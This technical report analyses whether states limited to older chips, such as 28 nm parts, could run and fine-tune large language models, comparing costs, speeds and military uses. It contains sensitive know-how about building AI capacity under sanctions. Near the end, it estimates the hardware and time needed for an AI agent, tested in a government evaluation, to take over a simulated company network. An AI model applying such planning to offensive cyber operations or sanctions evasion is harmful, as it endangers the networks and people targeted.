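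The TPU's weak point was its memory. At 34 GB/s, it needed about 2,700 operations per byte to keep its multipliers busy, compared with 591 for an H100. Four of the six networks were memory-bound, and Jouppi's team estimated that the K80's faster memory would have tripled the TPU's speed. Memory would have limited language models even more. At 8 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would just fit in the TPU's memory and could generate at most about five tokens per second. The TPU shows that a 28 nm chip can be very good at arithmetic, but a state that copied its design would get a chip poorly suited to generating text.

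### Nvidia's 12 nm chips and the working life of old hardware

The V100 has a stronger record than any other chip made on an older process because it has high-bandwidth memory. OpenAI used V100s to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By the usual rule, training it on 300 billion tokens took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. If each V100 ran at a third of its peak of 125 trillion operations per second, 10,000 of them would need about nine days. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took roughly 30 times as many operations to pre-train.

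V100s can also hold large models. In 2018 Nvidia began selling a server with sixteen of them and 512 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough for DeepSeek-R1 at four bits per parameter. The server uses up to 10 kilowatts. Its total memory bandwidth is 14,400 GB/s, nearly nine times that of the 16-chip HTX-301 server in the table.

The T4 is a smaller chip that Nvidia designed for inference. It uses GDDR6, a type of memory common in gaming cards, and doesn't need stacked memory or the packaging that goes with it. Its bandwidth is 320 GB/s, three times that of an HTX-301 chip, and it uses less than twice the power. A state with a 12 nm process and access to gaming memory could therefore do considerably better than one with a 28 nm process and DDR5.

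Large companies keep hardware of this age working. Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully utilised. TPUs of that age are 16 nm chips with high-bandwidth memory. Meta has extended the planned life of some older datacentres because it cannot buy new servers fast enough, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Both companies are short of new chips, so they would keep old ones running even if those were inefficient. Full utilisation shows that the old chips earn more than their electricity costs, but it does not show which jobs they do.

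Software support can end before the hardware fails. CUDA, the software that programs use to run on Nvidia chips, dropped support for the V100 in version 13, released in 2025. V100 owners can keep using older versions, but running newer models may then require extra programming.

### Groq's chip without DRAM

Groq's 14 nm chip keeps all its weights in SRAM, so it can read them at about 80,000 GB/s, 24 times the bandwidth of an H100. In early 2024 the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 241 tokens per second for a single user of Llama 2 70B on Groq's service, several times the speed of competing services that ran the model on graphics chips.

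The drawback is that each chip can hold only a small part of a large model. Groq needed hundreds of chips to run Llama 2 70B. DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1,700, which would use around half a megawatt at a few hundred watts each. Serving even a single user would require all of them. Nvidia has adopted the approach despite this. *Hot Chips 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Nvidia presented a rack called Groq 3 LPX in 2026 and says it is in production.

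A state with its own factory would need little of its output to make 1,700 chips. Groq's die measures 725 square millimetres, so about 73 fit on a wafer. If half of them were defective, 1,700 working chips would take about 47 wafers, or an hour's production at a plant that starts 40,000 wafers a month. SRAM cells are about twice as large at 28 nm, so the state would need about twice as many wafers. Linking thousands of chips and supplying the power would be harder, but the state would not need to buy any DRAM to hold the weights.

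### Small models on small chips

The best measured result with ordinary memory comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Pushing up to the Limit of Memory Bandwidth and Capacity Utilization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's LLaMA2-7B on a KV260, a small board with a 16 nm programmable chip. Because the chip is programmable, the team could test a processor design without manufacturing it. The chip belongs to the same Zynq line as the one in the Lancet-3 drone.

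The board had only 4 GB of memory and 19.2 GB/s of bandwidth. The team stored the weights in four bits, arranged them so that the chip could read them in long continuous stretches, and left out the operating system to save memory. The weights and KV cache filled 93% of the memory, which limited a conversation to 1,024 tokens. The board generated 4.9 tokens per second, out of a maximum of 5.8.

The team also collected results for other small computers running the same model at four bits.

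| Computer | Process | Bandwidth | Software | Tokens/s | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 28 nm | 12.8 GB/s | llama.cpp | 0.11 | 3% |
| KV260 | 16 nm | 19.2 GB/s | Custom design | 4.9 | 85% |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 nm | 68 GB/s | NanoLLM | 16.4 | 79% |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 8 nm | 204.8 GB/s | llama.cpp | 4.5 | 7% |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 8 nm | 204.8 GB/s | NanoLLM | 47.1 | 75% |

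With good software, the 16 nm board and the two 8 nm computers all generate about a quarter of a token per second for every GB/s of bandwidth. The newer process made almost no difference to that ratio, while software made a tenfold difference on the same AGX Orin. The Raspberry Pi's 3% therefore does not show what a well-programmed 28 nm chip could do.

More memory bandwidth also speeds up older programmable chips. The Alveo U280 is a 16 nm card with high-bandwidth memory. Its developers reported that it runs LLaMA2-7B at about 55 tokens per second, eleven times the KV260's speed.

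The KV260 reads a prompt about as slowly as it writes an answer, a serious weakness that isn't apparent from its writing speed. A 1,000-token prompt would take around three minutes to read. Li and colleagues gave the KV260 only enough multipliers to keep up with its memory, because more would have been idle while it wrote.

LLaMA2-7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current small models. The smaller Qwen 3.5, which scores about the same as Anthropic's flagship of August 2025, needs to read only 1.5 gigabytes from memory per token. At the same efficiency, the KV260's bandwidth would allow about 11 tokens per second, but the board has only 4 of the 18 gigabytes of memory needed to hold the model.

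*A 14.08-to-135.69Token/s ReRAM-on-Logic Stacked … Accelerator* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip made at 55 nm, a process from the mid-2000s, that reached a higher speed by reading less from memory. The chip, from a team led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, relies on speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts tokens. Four small dies of ReRAM, a memory that stores data as electrical resistance, sit on top of the logic die. They hold the small model's compressed weights, so the chip does not have to fetch those weights from DRAM.

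On a standard set of chat questions, a four-chip system running LLaMA2-7B is supposed to generate 17.8 tokens per second at 0.12 joules per token, or about 2 watts in total. Without speculative decoding, that speed would require about 62 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The design was 4.5 to 7.2 times as fast as ordinary speculative decoding at 16 bits. Most of the gain came from storing the large model's weights in four bits, which alone made the design nearly four times as fast.

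Dong and colleagues manufactured and measured the chip, but the system figure is less certain. They added an LPDDR3 memory interface and four-chip operation to every design to compare their chip fairly with others, so part of the result is probably modelled. The result is good evidence that a 55 nm process can support a language-model chip, but we can infer little from it about models a hundred times larger, which would also need a hundred times the memory.

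### The HTX-301 in detail

The HTX-301, made by the Taiwanese company Skymizer, is the only 28 nm chip with detailed public figures for a model as large as DeepSeek-R1. Yuan and Long described its specifications and prices in July 2026. Each chip performs 3.68 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has one 102 GB/s memory channel.

| | Four-chip card | Eight-chip card | Server with four four-chip cards |
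|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 512 GB | 512 GB |
| Bandwidth | 410 GB/s | 819 GB/s | 1,640 GB/s |
| 16-bit operations per second | 15 trillion | 29 trillion | 59 trillion |
| Power of the cards | 164 W | 328 W | 656 W |
| Price | $7,000 | $19,000 | $28,000 |

The prices are estimates based on parts, at about $1,000 per chip and $20 per gigabyte of DDR5. The server and the eight-chip card have the same amount of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek-R1, but the server has twice as many chips and so twice the bandwidth. The server is rated at 20.3 tokens per second for each of two streams. A single stream on the eight-chip card runs at about 16 tokens per second, because it can't share the reading of common weights with a second stream.

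One H100 cannot hold the model, so the smallest practical H100 system is a server with eight of them, which costs about $350,000. A small office that needs one or two streams could buy the 28 nm hardware for less than a tenth of that.

### What a million tokens costs

Yuan and Long compare running costs by assuming that the owner uses a machine continuously for two years, or 17,520 hours, and pays $0.20 per kilowatt-hour:

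- Hourly cost = purchase price / 17,520 + power in kilowatts × $0.20
- Cost per million tokens = hourly cost / millions of tokens written per hour

The server's $28,000 purchase price works out to $1.60 an hour, and electricity for the cards adds $0.13, for a total of $1.73. Two streams at 20.3 tokens per second each produce about 146,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $12.

| System | Price | Streams | Tokens/s per stream | Cost per million tokens |
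|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip HTX-301 card | $19,000 | 1 | 16 | $20 |
| One HTX-301 server | $28,000 | 2 | 20.3 | $12 |
| Eight HTX-301 servers | $224,000 | 16 | 20.3 | $12 |
| Eight H100s | $350,000 | 16 | 17 | $21 |
| Eight H100s, more heavily loaded | $350,000 | 100 | 6 | $9.41 |
| 96 H100s | About $4 million | Thousands | – | $0.26 |

Per token, eight H100s with sixteen streams cost about 80 times as much as the large cluster, and the 28 nm server costs 46 times as much, because thousands of users share each reading of the weights on the cluster. Older chips therefore compete only with small installations of H100s, and even then the result depends on the speed users want. With 100 streams, the eight H100s are cheaper than the HTX-301. Yuan and Long rule this case out because they consider 6 tokens per second too slow, but many people read at about that speed, and agents that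 work overnight don't need to be faster.

The cost per token also depends on the assumption that the server runs continuously. More than 90% of the HTX-301 server's hourly cost is its purchase price, so if it were busy for only six hours a day, each token would cost nearly four times as much. An owner who kept it for four years instead of two would pay a little over half as much per token. Electricity hardly affects the comparison, since the cards in eight HTX-301 servers use about 5.2 kilowatts and the eight H100s use about 5.

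The formula covers only the tokens that the model writes. Even at its peak arithmetic speed, the $28,000 server would need 13 seconds to read a 10,000-token prompt. Skymizer (2026) recommends using existing graphics chips for this stage and the HTX-301 for decode. A state without modern graphics chips would have to read its prompts on the slow hardware, so its answers would cost more than $12 per million written tokens.

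### Rated speed against measured speed

The H100 speeds for the eight-chip system were measured, while 20.3 tokens per second is a rated speed. Skymizer's chief executive and a product director helped Yuan and Long with configurations, prices and capabilities. Yuan works at the company ByteFuture and Long at Texas State University.

The HTX-301 server's rated speed is at least physically possible. With two streams, the server has to read about 14.5 gigabytes per token, so its bandwidth of 1,640 GB/s allows at most 113 tokens per second in total. The rated total is 40.6, or 36% of that maximum. The KV260 reached 85% of its own maximum, but it was a single chip. The HTX-301's sixteen chips have to exchange messages for every token, and waiting for those messages may account for much of the remaining 64%.

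Measured H100 systems reach much less than 36% of the speed their memory bandwidth allows. With sixteen streams, DeepSeek-R1 reads roughly 8.6 gigabytes per token if the work is spread evenly across its experts. At that rate, eight H100s, with 26,800 GB/s of bandwidth, could generate about 3,100 tokens per second. Their measured speed was about 270, or 9% of that limit. If the HTX-301 server also reached only 9%, each user would get about 5 tokens per second and the cost would rise to about $49 per million tokens. If better software brought the H100s up to 36%, their cost would fall to about $5 per million. Either change alone would reverse the comparison, so the claim that 28 nm chips are cheaper per token depends on an untested rating. The claim about purchase price is much safer because it depends mainly on the memory needed to hold the model.

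The published descriptions of the product also differ. The card that Skymizer announced in April 2026 had six chips, 384 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of about 240 watts. Yuan and Long describe cards with four and eight chips, which may be later versions. The chip seems to be the same, since six chips at 41 watts each would draw 246 watts, close to the announced figure. Skymizer said the six-chip card could run models with 700 billion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters would take up 350 gigabytes, which leaves little room for the KV cache. Yuan and Long allow about 400 gigabytes for DeepSeek-R1, more than that card has.

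Press coverage made the card look faster than it is. TechRadar's *Tiny company steals AMD's thunder and challenges Nvidia* mentions 30 tokens per second at 100 GB/s, and 240 tokens per second with the small Llama2 7B. The lower figure cannot be for a 700-billion-parameter model, because at that speed and bandwidth the chip can read only 3.3 gigabytes per token, about the size of Llama2 7B at four bits. Wccftech identifies the 240 tokens per second as prefill speed, the rate at which the chip processes a prompt. Processing a prompt that fast would take about 3.4 trillion operations per second, close to the chip's stated peak, whereas generating text that fast would take more than eight times its bandwidth.

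### Whether anyone has tested it

In April Skymizer offered only a preview and early access, and TechRadar noted that the card still awaited real-world testing. Skymizer showed it in June at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei, according to DIGITIMES's *Skymizer launches HTX301 decode-first accelerator to bring large-model inference on-premises* (2026). The Institute for Information Industry (2026), a Taiwanese technology institute and Skymizer partner, named a knowledge-management system for the New Taipei Metro as the chip's main reference deployment but gave no speeds. In July Yuan and Long wrote that no product of this type was shipping yet.

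In November Skymizer (2026) announced that it would show Kimi K3 on a single air-cooled server with 2 terabytes of memory. K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes at four bits, so it would fit. If the server contained four of the eight-chip cards, it could write at most 63 tokens per second for one stream, or about 23 at 36% of that ceiling. Skymizer did not publish a speed, and there appears to be no independent measurement of the HTX-301.

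Skymizer's next chip, Flow (T12), moves to a newer 12 nm process and uses LPDDR5 memory, and the company expects three cards drawing 750 watts in total to run models with 3 trillion parameters (Liu, 2026, *Skymizer partners with Egis to develop 12nm and 6nm AI accelerators*). Skymizer also plans a 6 nm version, which Yuan and Long warn would be faster but give up much of the chip's advantage in cost and supply.

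Apex Compute, another start-up, is preparing a 12 nm chip and projects 20 times the performance of an Nvidia Jetson. So far it has measured only a prototype on a programmable chip. The company assumes 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth, about one and a half times the 68 GB/s that Li and colleagues list for the Orin Nano. Any twentyfold gain would therefore have to come mostly from faster arithmetic, which would do little to speed up text generation for a single user.

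### Memory, design tools and software

Yuan and Long describe the HTX-301's supply chain as free of scarce parts, because it uses no high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging or leading-edge logic. But ordinary DRAM has become scarce too. CNAS reports that more than 20 companies made significant amounts of it in the 1990s, and that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now dominate. Some DRAM prices rose by over 600% in 2025, and the chief executive of SK Hynix has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. Making high-bandwidth memory worsens the shortage, because each gigabyte takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Yuan and Long themselves write that the shortage led Apple in 2026 to stop selling its Mac Studio computer with 128 gigabytes of memory or more.

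The 512 gigabytes of memory in the HTX-301 server cost about $10,000. If the price of memory doubled, the server would cost about $38,000 and its tokens about $16 per million. The increase would affect a state that made its own chips even more. Yuan and Long put the price of a 28 nm wafer at about a sixth of a leading-edge one, which suggests a price of roughly $3,000. If a wafer yielded only 50 working chips, each would cost $60 to manufacture, so most of the $1,000 price must pay for design, packaging, testing and profit. Manufacturing sixteen chips would cost $960, less than a tenth of the cost of their memory.

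High memory prices would probably not stop a determined government. A thousand such servers would need 512 terabytes of DRAM, as much as 32,000 PCs with 16 gigabytes each, and manufacturers sell more than 200 million PCs a year. China also has its own DRAM manufacturer, CXMT. A smaller state under sanctions would have to import memory, but it could buy standard modules or take them out of used computers.

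The chip also needs a design. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell most of the software that engineers use to lay out and check chips, and in 2025 the US government blocked their sales to China for several weeks. Chip designers usually license the circuits that connect a processor to DDR5 memory from specialist firms. AI is making some of this work easier. *openTPU*, by FeSens, presents an AI accelerator that AI developed, along with an instruction set, simulator and compiler. The accelerator runs small Qwen models on a Kintex-7, a 28 nm programmable chip. Manufacturing a chip from such a design would still require the layout software, the memory circuits and a manufacturer's cooperation.

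Software may take the longest to get right. Skymizer's engineers had worked for over a decade on compilers, the programs that translate a model into instructions for a chip, before the HTX-301. The AGX Orin was ten times as fast with NanoLLM as with llama.cpp, and a new chip has no equivalent of NanoLLM until its owner writes one. Each new model design, such as one with a different form of attention, then needs more of this work before the chip can run it well.

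## Which inference jobs can older chips do at tolerable cost?

At its maker's rated speed, generating a million tokens on the 28 nm HTX-301 server costs about $12, or 46 times the cost on a cluster of 96 H100s. A company that charged such prices for access to a model would lose its customers. A defence ministry doesn't depend on customers, so it can tolerate using the older chips if the money, delay and power involved are all small compared with the military value of the job.

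One stream on the server costs 87 cents an hour, including the hardware. If it helps an intelligence analyst who costs the state $50 an hour, it pays for itself by saving about one minute of the analyst's time each hour. The same stream would cost two cents an hour on the H100 cluster, but saving 85 cents would hardly affect the ministry's decision to use the model.

Whether a delay is tolerable depends on the deadline. A model that takes ten minutes to respond can write a summary for a morning briefing, but it is too slow for a drone in the last seconds of its flight. Power use matters mostly where there is no grid electricity. The server's cards use 656 watts, which a portable generator can supply but a soldier's batteries can't sustain for long.

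The table grades seven jobs. "Good" means the delay and cost hardly matter, "slow but usable" means people have to plan around the delay, and "poor" means the delay defeats the purpose or the cost would be a large item in most defence budgets. Except in the first row, the figures are for HTX-301 servers running DeepSeek-R1, with two streams per server at the rated 20.3 tokens per second each. They assume that the chips reach half their peak arithmetic speed when reading input, which is generous for new hardware and means a server reads about 400 tokens per second.

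| Job | Grade | Performance on older chips | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition on a device | Good | A 16 nm module has about five times the arithmetic speed needed for 30 images a second | Weight and battery power |
| Overnight document processing | Good | About 2,900 short documents per server per night | Number of servers |
| A few analysts in conversation | Good | Four times reading speed | Number of people waiting at once |
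| Long prompts | Slow but usable | At least 4 minutes for 100,000 tokens | Arithmetic |
| Long chains of reasoning | Slow but usable | 25 minutes for 30,000 tokens | Memory bandwidth |
| Real-time dialogue | Poor if the model has to reason first | 25 seconds of silence for 500 tokens of thought | Memory bandwidth |
| Thousands of agents | Poor, except for rich states | $140 million for 10,000 agents at half the commercial pace | Money and memory |

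The document figure assumes 2,000 tokens of text and a 200-token summary. Reading takes about five seconds, and writing takes another five at 40.6 tokens per second for the two streams together. Each document costs about half a cent, and 35 servers, which cost just under $1 million, could process 100,000 documents in an eight-hour night. Ma and Patterson point out that batch work doesn't need quick responses, so the ministry could also have each server work on 16 documents at once. If the server still reached the same share of its memory bandwidth, its total writing speed would rise by about 70%, but it would not read any faster.

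### Long prompts

A 100,000-token prompt is about as long as a 75,000-word book. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so reading the prompt takes 2 × 37 billion × 100,000, or 7.4 × 10¹⁵, operations. The HTX-301 server peaks at 59 trillion operations per second, and at half that speed it would need just over four minutes. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by developers of open-source software for running models, reports that each server of eight H100s in their cluster read 52,300 tokens per second, though in prompts of only 2,000 tokens. At that rate, one server would read the 100,000-token prompt in about two seconds.

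Both times leave out attention, which compares about 5 billion pairs of tokens in a 100,000-token prompt. DeepSeek-R1 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each, and each head performs 640 operations per pair, so each pair takes about 5 million operations. Attention therefore adds 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than three times the rest of the work. With attention included, the 28 nm server would need about 18 minutes and the H100s about eight seconds. Newer models need less computation for attention. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two forms of attention that compress earlier tokens, one of which also picks out only the most relevant ones, so four minutes is more realistic than 18 for a recent model of R1's size.

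An owner can shorten the wait by using more chips, because they can process different parts of a prompt at the same time. The speed depends heavily on how the work is divided. The vLLM team (2026), which develops software for serving models, found that eight modern chips processed a 32,000-token prompt 2.65 times as fast when each took part of the prompt as when each held part of the model's matrices and worked on the whole prompt.

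The model also needs to read a document only once if its owner saves the KV cache. For 100,000 tokens, R1's cache is about 7 gigabytes, which the server can load from an ordinary solid-state disk in a few seconds. A headquarters could have the server read its manuals and standing orders overnight, then let staff ask questions about them all day without the long wait.

### Reasoning and live conversation

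At 20 tokens per second, a 30,000-token chain of reasoning takes 25 minutes and costs about 36 cents. If the server reached only 9% of its bandwidth limit, as measured H100 systems do, the chain would take 100 minutes. More servers could run more chains at once but would hardly speed up any single chain. At the rated speed, one server could finish 38 chains in an eight-hour night, enough for a planning staff that wants several attempts at each of a few hard problems.

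Commercial services have a smaller lead here than on long prompts. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 43 developers using two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median speed, including the wait for the first token, was 47 tokens per second for Claude Code and 34 for Codex. At those speeds, 30,000 tokens take 11 to 15 minutes.

A smaller model could make up some of the difference. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash performs comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget. V4-Flash reads about a quarter as many bytes per token, so if memory bandwidth limits speed, it could generate twice as many tokens in roughly half the time.

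People speak at about 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens per second, and the server writes six times as fast, so it can keep up with live conversation once it starts answering. But if the model thinks for 500 tokens first, the user waits 25 seconds. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips would need about 1.5 seconds with a model of similar size, because special software lets them write 340 tokens per second for one user, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. Yuan and Long themselves exclude urgent single-user work above 20 tokens per second from the jobs that suit the HTX-301.

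Fast generation is expensive on modern chips too. SemiAnalysis found that raising V4-Pro's speed on Nvidia's GB200 system from 100 to 200 tokens per second per user increased the cost per token about twentyfold. Groq's SRAM design could avoid the delay even with chips made on an older manufacturing process, but it would need well over a thousand of them. For most voice systems, a small model that answers without a reasoning step would be the practical choice.

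### From a hundred streams to a million

Each $28,000 server handles two streams, so the hardware needed grows in proportion to the number of streams. The wafer figures in the table assume 200-square-millimetre chips, 80% of which work, which gives about 245 good chips per wafer.

| Streams | Cost | Chips | Wafers | DRAM | Power of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.4 million | 800 | 4 | 26 terabytes | 33 kilowatts |
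| 10,000 | $140 million | 80,000 | 330 | 2.6 petabytes | 3.3 megawatts |
| 1,000,000 | $14 billion | 8 million | 33,000 | 256 petabytes | 330 megawatts |

Almost any state could afford a hundred streams. Ten thousand would cost less than two F-35 fighter jets. The chatbot portal for three million people in the earlier example would need 30,000 streams and cost $420 million. A million streams would cost more than most countries' annual defence budgets and draw as much power as a large datacentre, not counting cooling.

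A state would run short of money or memory long before it ran short of wafers. A plant that starts 40,000 wafers a month could make the chips for 10,000 streams in about six hours, and those for a million streams in 25 days. At roughly $3,000 per wafer, the wafers for 10,000 streams would cost a state with its own factory about $1 million. The memory for those streams would cost $51 million at $20 per gigabyte.

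Memory may become cheaper again. Ma and Patterson found that the cost per gigabyte of DDR4, the previous standard type of commodity DRAM, almost halved between 2022 and 2025. They expect the long-term decline to continue despite the 2026 price surge.

Accepting slower streams would save far more. With 16 streams on each server, the streams would share more memory reads, and each would run at about four tokens per second if the server still used the same share of its memory bandwidth. Ten thousand streams would then cost $17.5 million instead of $140 million. Four tokens per second is slightly slower than people read, but it is fast enough for work that nobody needs to read as it is generated.

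An H100 cluster would still be far cheaper. At LMSYS's measured speed, 96 H100s generate about 267,000 tokens per second, equal to the output of 13,000 streams at 20.3 tokens per second each. They cost about $4 million, or $300 per stream, compared with $14,000 on the 28 nm servers. They use about 60 kilowatts, whereas the cards for 10,000 streams on the older chips use 3.3 megawatts. Neither figure includes the hardware for reading prompts. Newer chips widen the speed gap. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) measured 2.7 times as many tokens per second from each GB200 chip as from an H100.

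A state that could smuggle in 96 H100s would therefore get more text from them than from $140 million of 28 nm hardware. The price difference matters most in competition with a rival, such as a race to find flaws in the same software, where the side with modern chips could generate about 46 times as many tokens for the same money.

### Larger and smaller models

DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs at least 800 gigabytes for its weights, so it would need two HTX-301 servers, which together have 32 chips and 1,024 gigabytes of memory and cost $56,000. The pair can read 3,280 gigabytes per second, and V4-Pro requires reading 24.5 gigabytes per token, so they could generate at most 134 tokens per second. At 36% of that maximum, the share implied by R1's rating, they would generate 48 tokens per second, or two streams of 24 each. That may be optimistic, because the servers would have to exchange messages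 for every token.

A V4-Pro stream would therefore cost about twice as much as an R1 stream, mainly because V4-Pro needs twice the memory. The smaller Qwen 3.5 fits on a single HTX-301 chip, which could generate about 24 tokens per second at the same 36%.

| Model | Tokens/s per stream | Cost of 10,000 streams | Chips | DRAM | Power of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen 3.5 (35 billion parameters) | 24 | $17.5 million | 10,000 | 0.3 petabytes | 0.4 megawatts |
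| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 20 | $140 million | 80,000 | 2.6 petabytes | 3.3 megawatts |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) | 24 | $280 million | 160,000 | 5.1 petabytes | 6.6 megawatts |

The large model costs 16 times as much to run as the small one. A ministry with older chips would therefore have good reason to use the small model for translation and routine summaries and keep the large one for work that needs it.

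SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running V4-Pro on Nvidia's current GB300 at $0.055 to $0.098 per million tokens, input and output combined, depending on the speed each user gets. This is for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, or nine tokens in total for each one written, so a million written tokens cost $0.50 to $0.88, including the cost of reading the prompts. The same work on the pair of HTX-301 servers would cost about $33 per million written tokens, or roughly 40 to 65 times as much.

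### How many tokens agents use

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models fix 500 real software problems. On average, a fix took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Nearly all of them were input, because at each step an agent adds the result of its last action to its context and sends everything back to the model. *CacheWise* (2026) found that, without stored caches, coding agents read about 21 times as many tokens per token written as chatbots do.

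Several studies have measured how long the contexts get:

- In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median step had 119,000 tokens of earlier context, 875 new tokens and 214 tokens of output.
- vLLM reports a median input of 142,000 tokens and a median output of 444 in SemiAnalysis's benchmark, which replays real coding sessions.
- *TraceDance* (2026) found shorter sessions, with an average of 62,000 tokens by the last turn in Claude Code and 43,000 in OpenClaw, another agent program.

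These inputs would be too much for an older chip to reprocess at every step, but Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7% of the input tokens came from a stored cache. The next table uses their figures to estimate how long one step would take on the HTX-301 server. It assumes a model of R1's size with a newer, more efficient form of attention, since R1's own would be very slow with contexts this long.

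| | Median step | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens to read | 875 | 6,550 |
| Tokens to write | 214 | 523 |
| Time on the 28 nm server | 13 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Time on the commercial services | 5 seconds | 11.5 seconds |

The average is much higher than the median because a few steps miss the cache and require rereading a long context. A developer's request took 8.8 model calls on average, which would take about six minutes on the 28 nm server, compared with 1.7 minutes on the commercial services. Running the tools took another 2.5 minutes in either case, so the whole request would take about nine minutes instead of four. Without any cache, the model calls alone would take nearly an hour.

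Keeping the cache is harder than these averages suggest. Zhu and colleagues found that cache misses caused 3.8 times as much reading as new text did, mostly because services had deleted the cache while the user was thinking. A state with its own servers could avoid much of this by keeping caches on disk, as DeepSeek does. But a private system can also get less from its cache than a commercial service. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, followed one developer who used Claude for four weeks and then an open GLM model on the company's own modern chips. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input with Claude and 86.4% with GLM, so the private system read about 19 times as large a share of its input from scratch.

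The private system also made more mistakes. Fixes accounted for 75% of the developer's code changes with GLM and 46% with Claude. The agent software differed as well as the model, and one developer is a small sample. Still, every failed attempt wastes more time on slow hardware. Bai and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same task could differ thirtyfold in the number of tokens used, and that the runs using the most tokens were no more successful. On average, Kimi K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. An owner of older chips would benefit from choosing a model that uses fewer tokens and stopping runs that go on too long.

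With two agents per server, 10,000 agents would cost $140 million, and each would work at roughly half the commercial pace. Modern hardware is again much cheaper. vLLM ran 256 agent sessions with V4-Pro on 12 GB300 chips for $27.72 an hour, or 11 cents per session-hour, and most sessions ran at 58 tokens per second or more. A V4-Pro stream on the older chips would cost about $1.73 an hour, roughly 16 times as much, and run at less than half the speed. The cost ratio is approximate because the two estimates count ownership costs differently.

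Running a few agents is much easier, even with a very large model. In the British and American test of Kimi K3, one attempt to take over a simulated company network used up to 100 million tokens. If the mix of tokens matched Zhu and colleagues' logs, about 4.3 million of them would be new and the model would write about 340,000 more. Four HTX-301 servers, which cost $112,000, have enough memory for K3 and could finish an attempt in about four hours, not counting the time spent on attention. A 90% chance of taking over that undefended network would require 22 attempts, which would take about four days, or about ten days if the chips reached only 9% of their bandwidth limit.

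## Which kinds of fine-tuning can older chips do?

The HTX-301 server uses sixteen 28 nm chips. It has nearly twice the memory bandwidth of a single V100, a 12 nm chip from 2017 (1,640 GB/s versus 900 GB/s), but less than half the arithmetic speed. This gives the server an advantage in generating text, which depends mostly on bandwidth. Fine-tuning depends mostly on arithmetic speed, so the V100 could do it faster, provided the job fits in its memory.

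### How fine-tuning differs from inference

Fine-tuning on examples starts with a forward pass over a batch of text, which is the same work as prefill. The backward pass then computes each weight's gradient, a number that shows how a small change in the weight would affect the error. A procedure called the optimiser uses the gradients to adjust the weights, and the cycle repeats with the next batch.

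As in prefill, slow memory has little effect on fine-tuning speed. With a batch of 8,192 tokens and 16 bits per weight, the chip performs about 8,192 operations per byte of weights it reads, far above the V100's ridge point of 139.

The chip also needs to support the backward pass. Google's first TPU could only run finished models, so the company built a second generation for training and deployed it in 2017. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) explains that training needs derivatives and transposed matrices, more memory to keep intermediate results for the backward pass, and number formats with a wider range than 8-bit integers. Training also needs more flexible programming and faster links between chips.

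Skymizer sells the HTX-301 for inference. Its 16-bit arithmetic is precise enough for training, but the backward pass may need software that nobody has written or circuits that the chip lacks. Its 28 nm process is no obstacle, since researchers routinely trained neural networks on 28 nm graphics chips such as the K80 in the mid-2010s. A state designing its own chip could include the hardware needed for training.

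### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, and memory is the main difficulty. Most developers use an optimiser called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter for this method:

- 2 bytes for the weight at 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, because small adjustments would vanish in 16-bit rounding
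- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages

At 16 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 gigabytes, the combined memory of 35 V100s with 32 gigabytes each. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that per-parameter figure. Some systems also keep a 32-bit copy of the gradients, which raises the total to 20 bytes per parameter, or 1,400 gigabytes.

Most of this data can sit in ordinary memory. *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) kept the 16-bit weights on the graphics chip and moved the gradients, the optimiser's records and the updates to the host computer. An ordinary processor is fast enough for the updates because they involve each weight only once per batch, while the forward and backward passes involve every weight for every token. One V100 could then train a 10-billion-parameter model at 40 trillion operations per second,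 about a third of the chip's peak. Without the method, the largest model that fitted had 1.4 billion parameters and trained at 30 trillion operations per second.

In *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021), Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues extended the idea to solid-state disks. Their server had sixteen V100s, 0.5 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory and 28 terabytes of disk. It sustained over 40 trillion operations per second per chip on models of up to 100 billion parameters, and it could train a model with a trillion parameters. They noted that one such server has enough arithmetic capacity to fine-tune GPT-3 in a reasonable time, although eight such servers could barely hold the model with earlier software.

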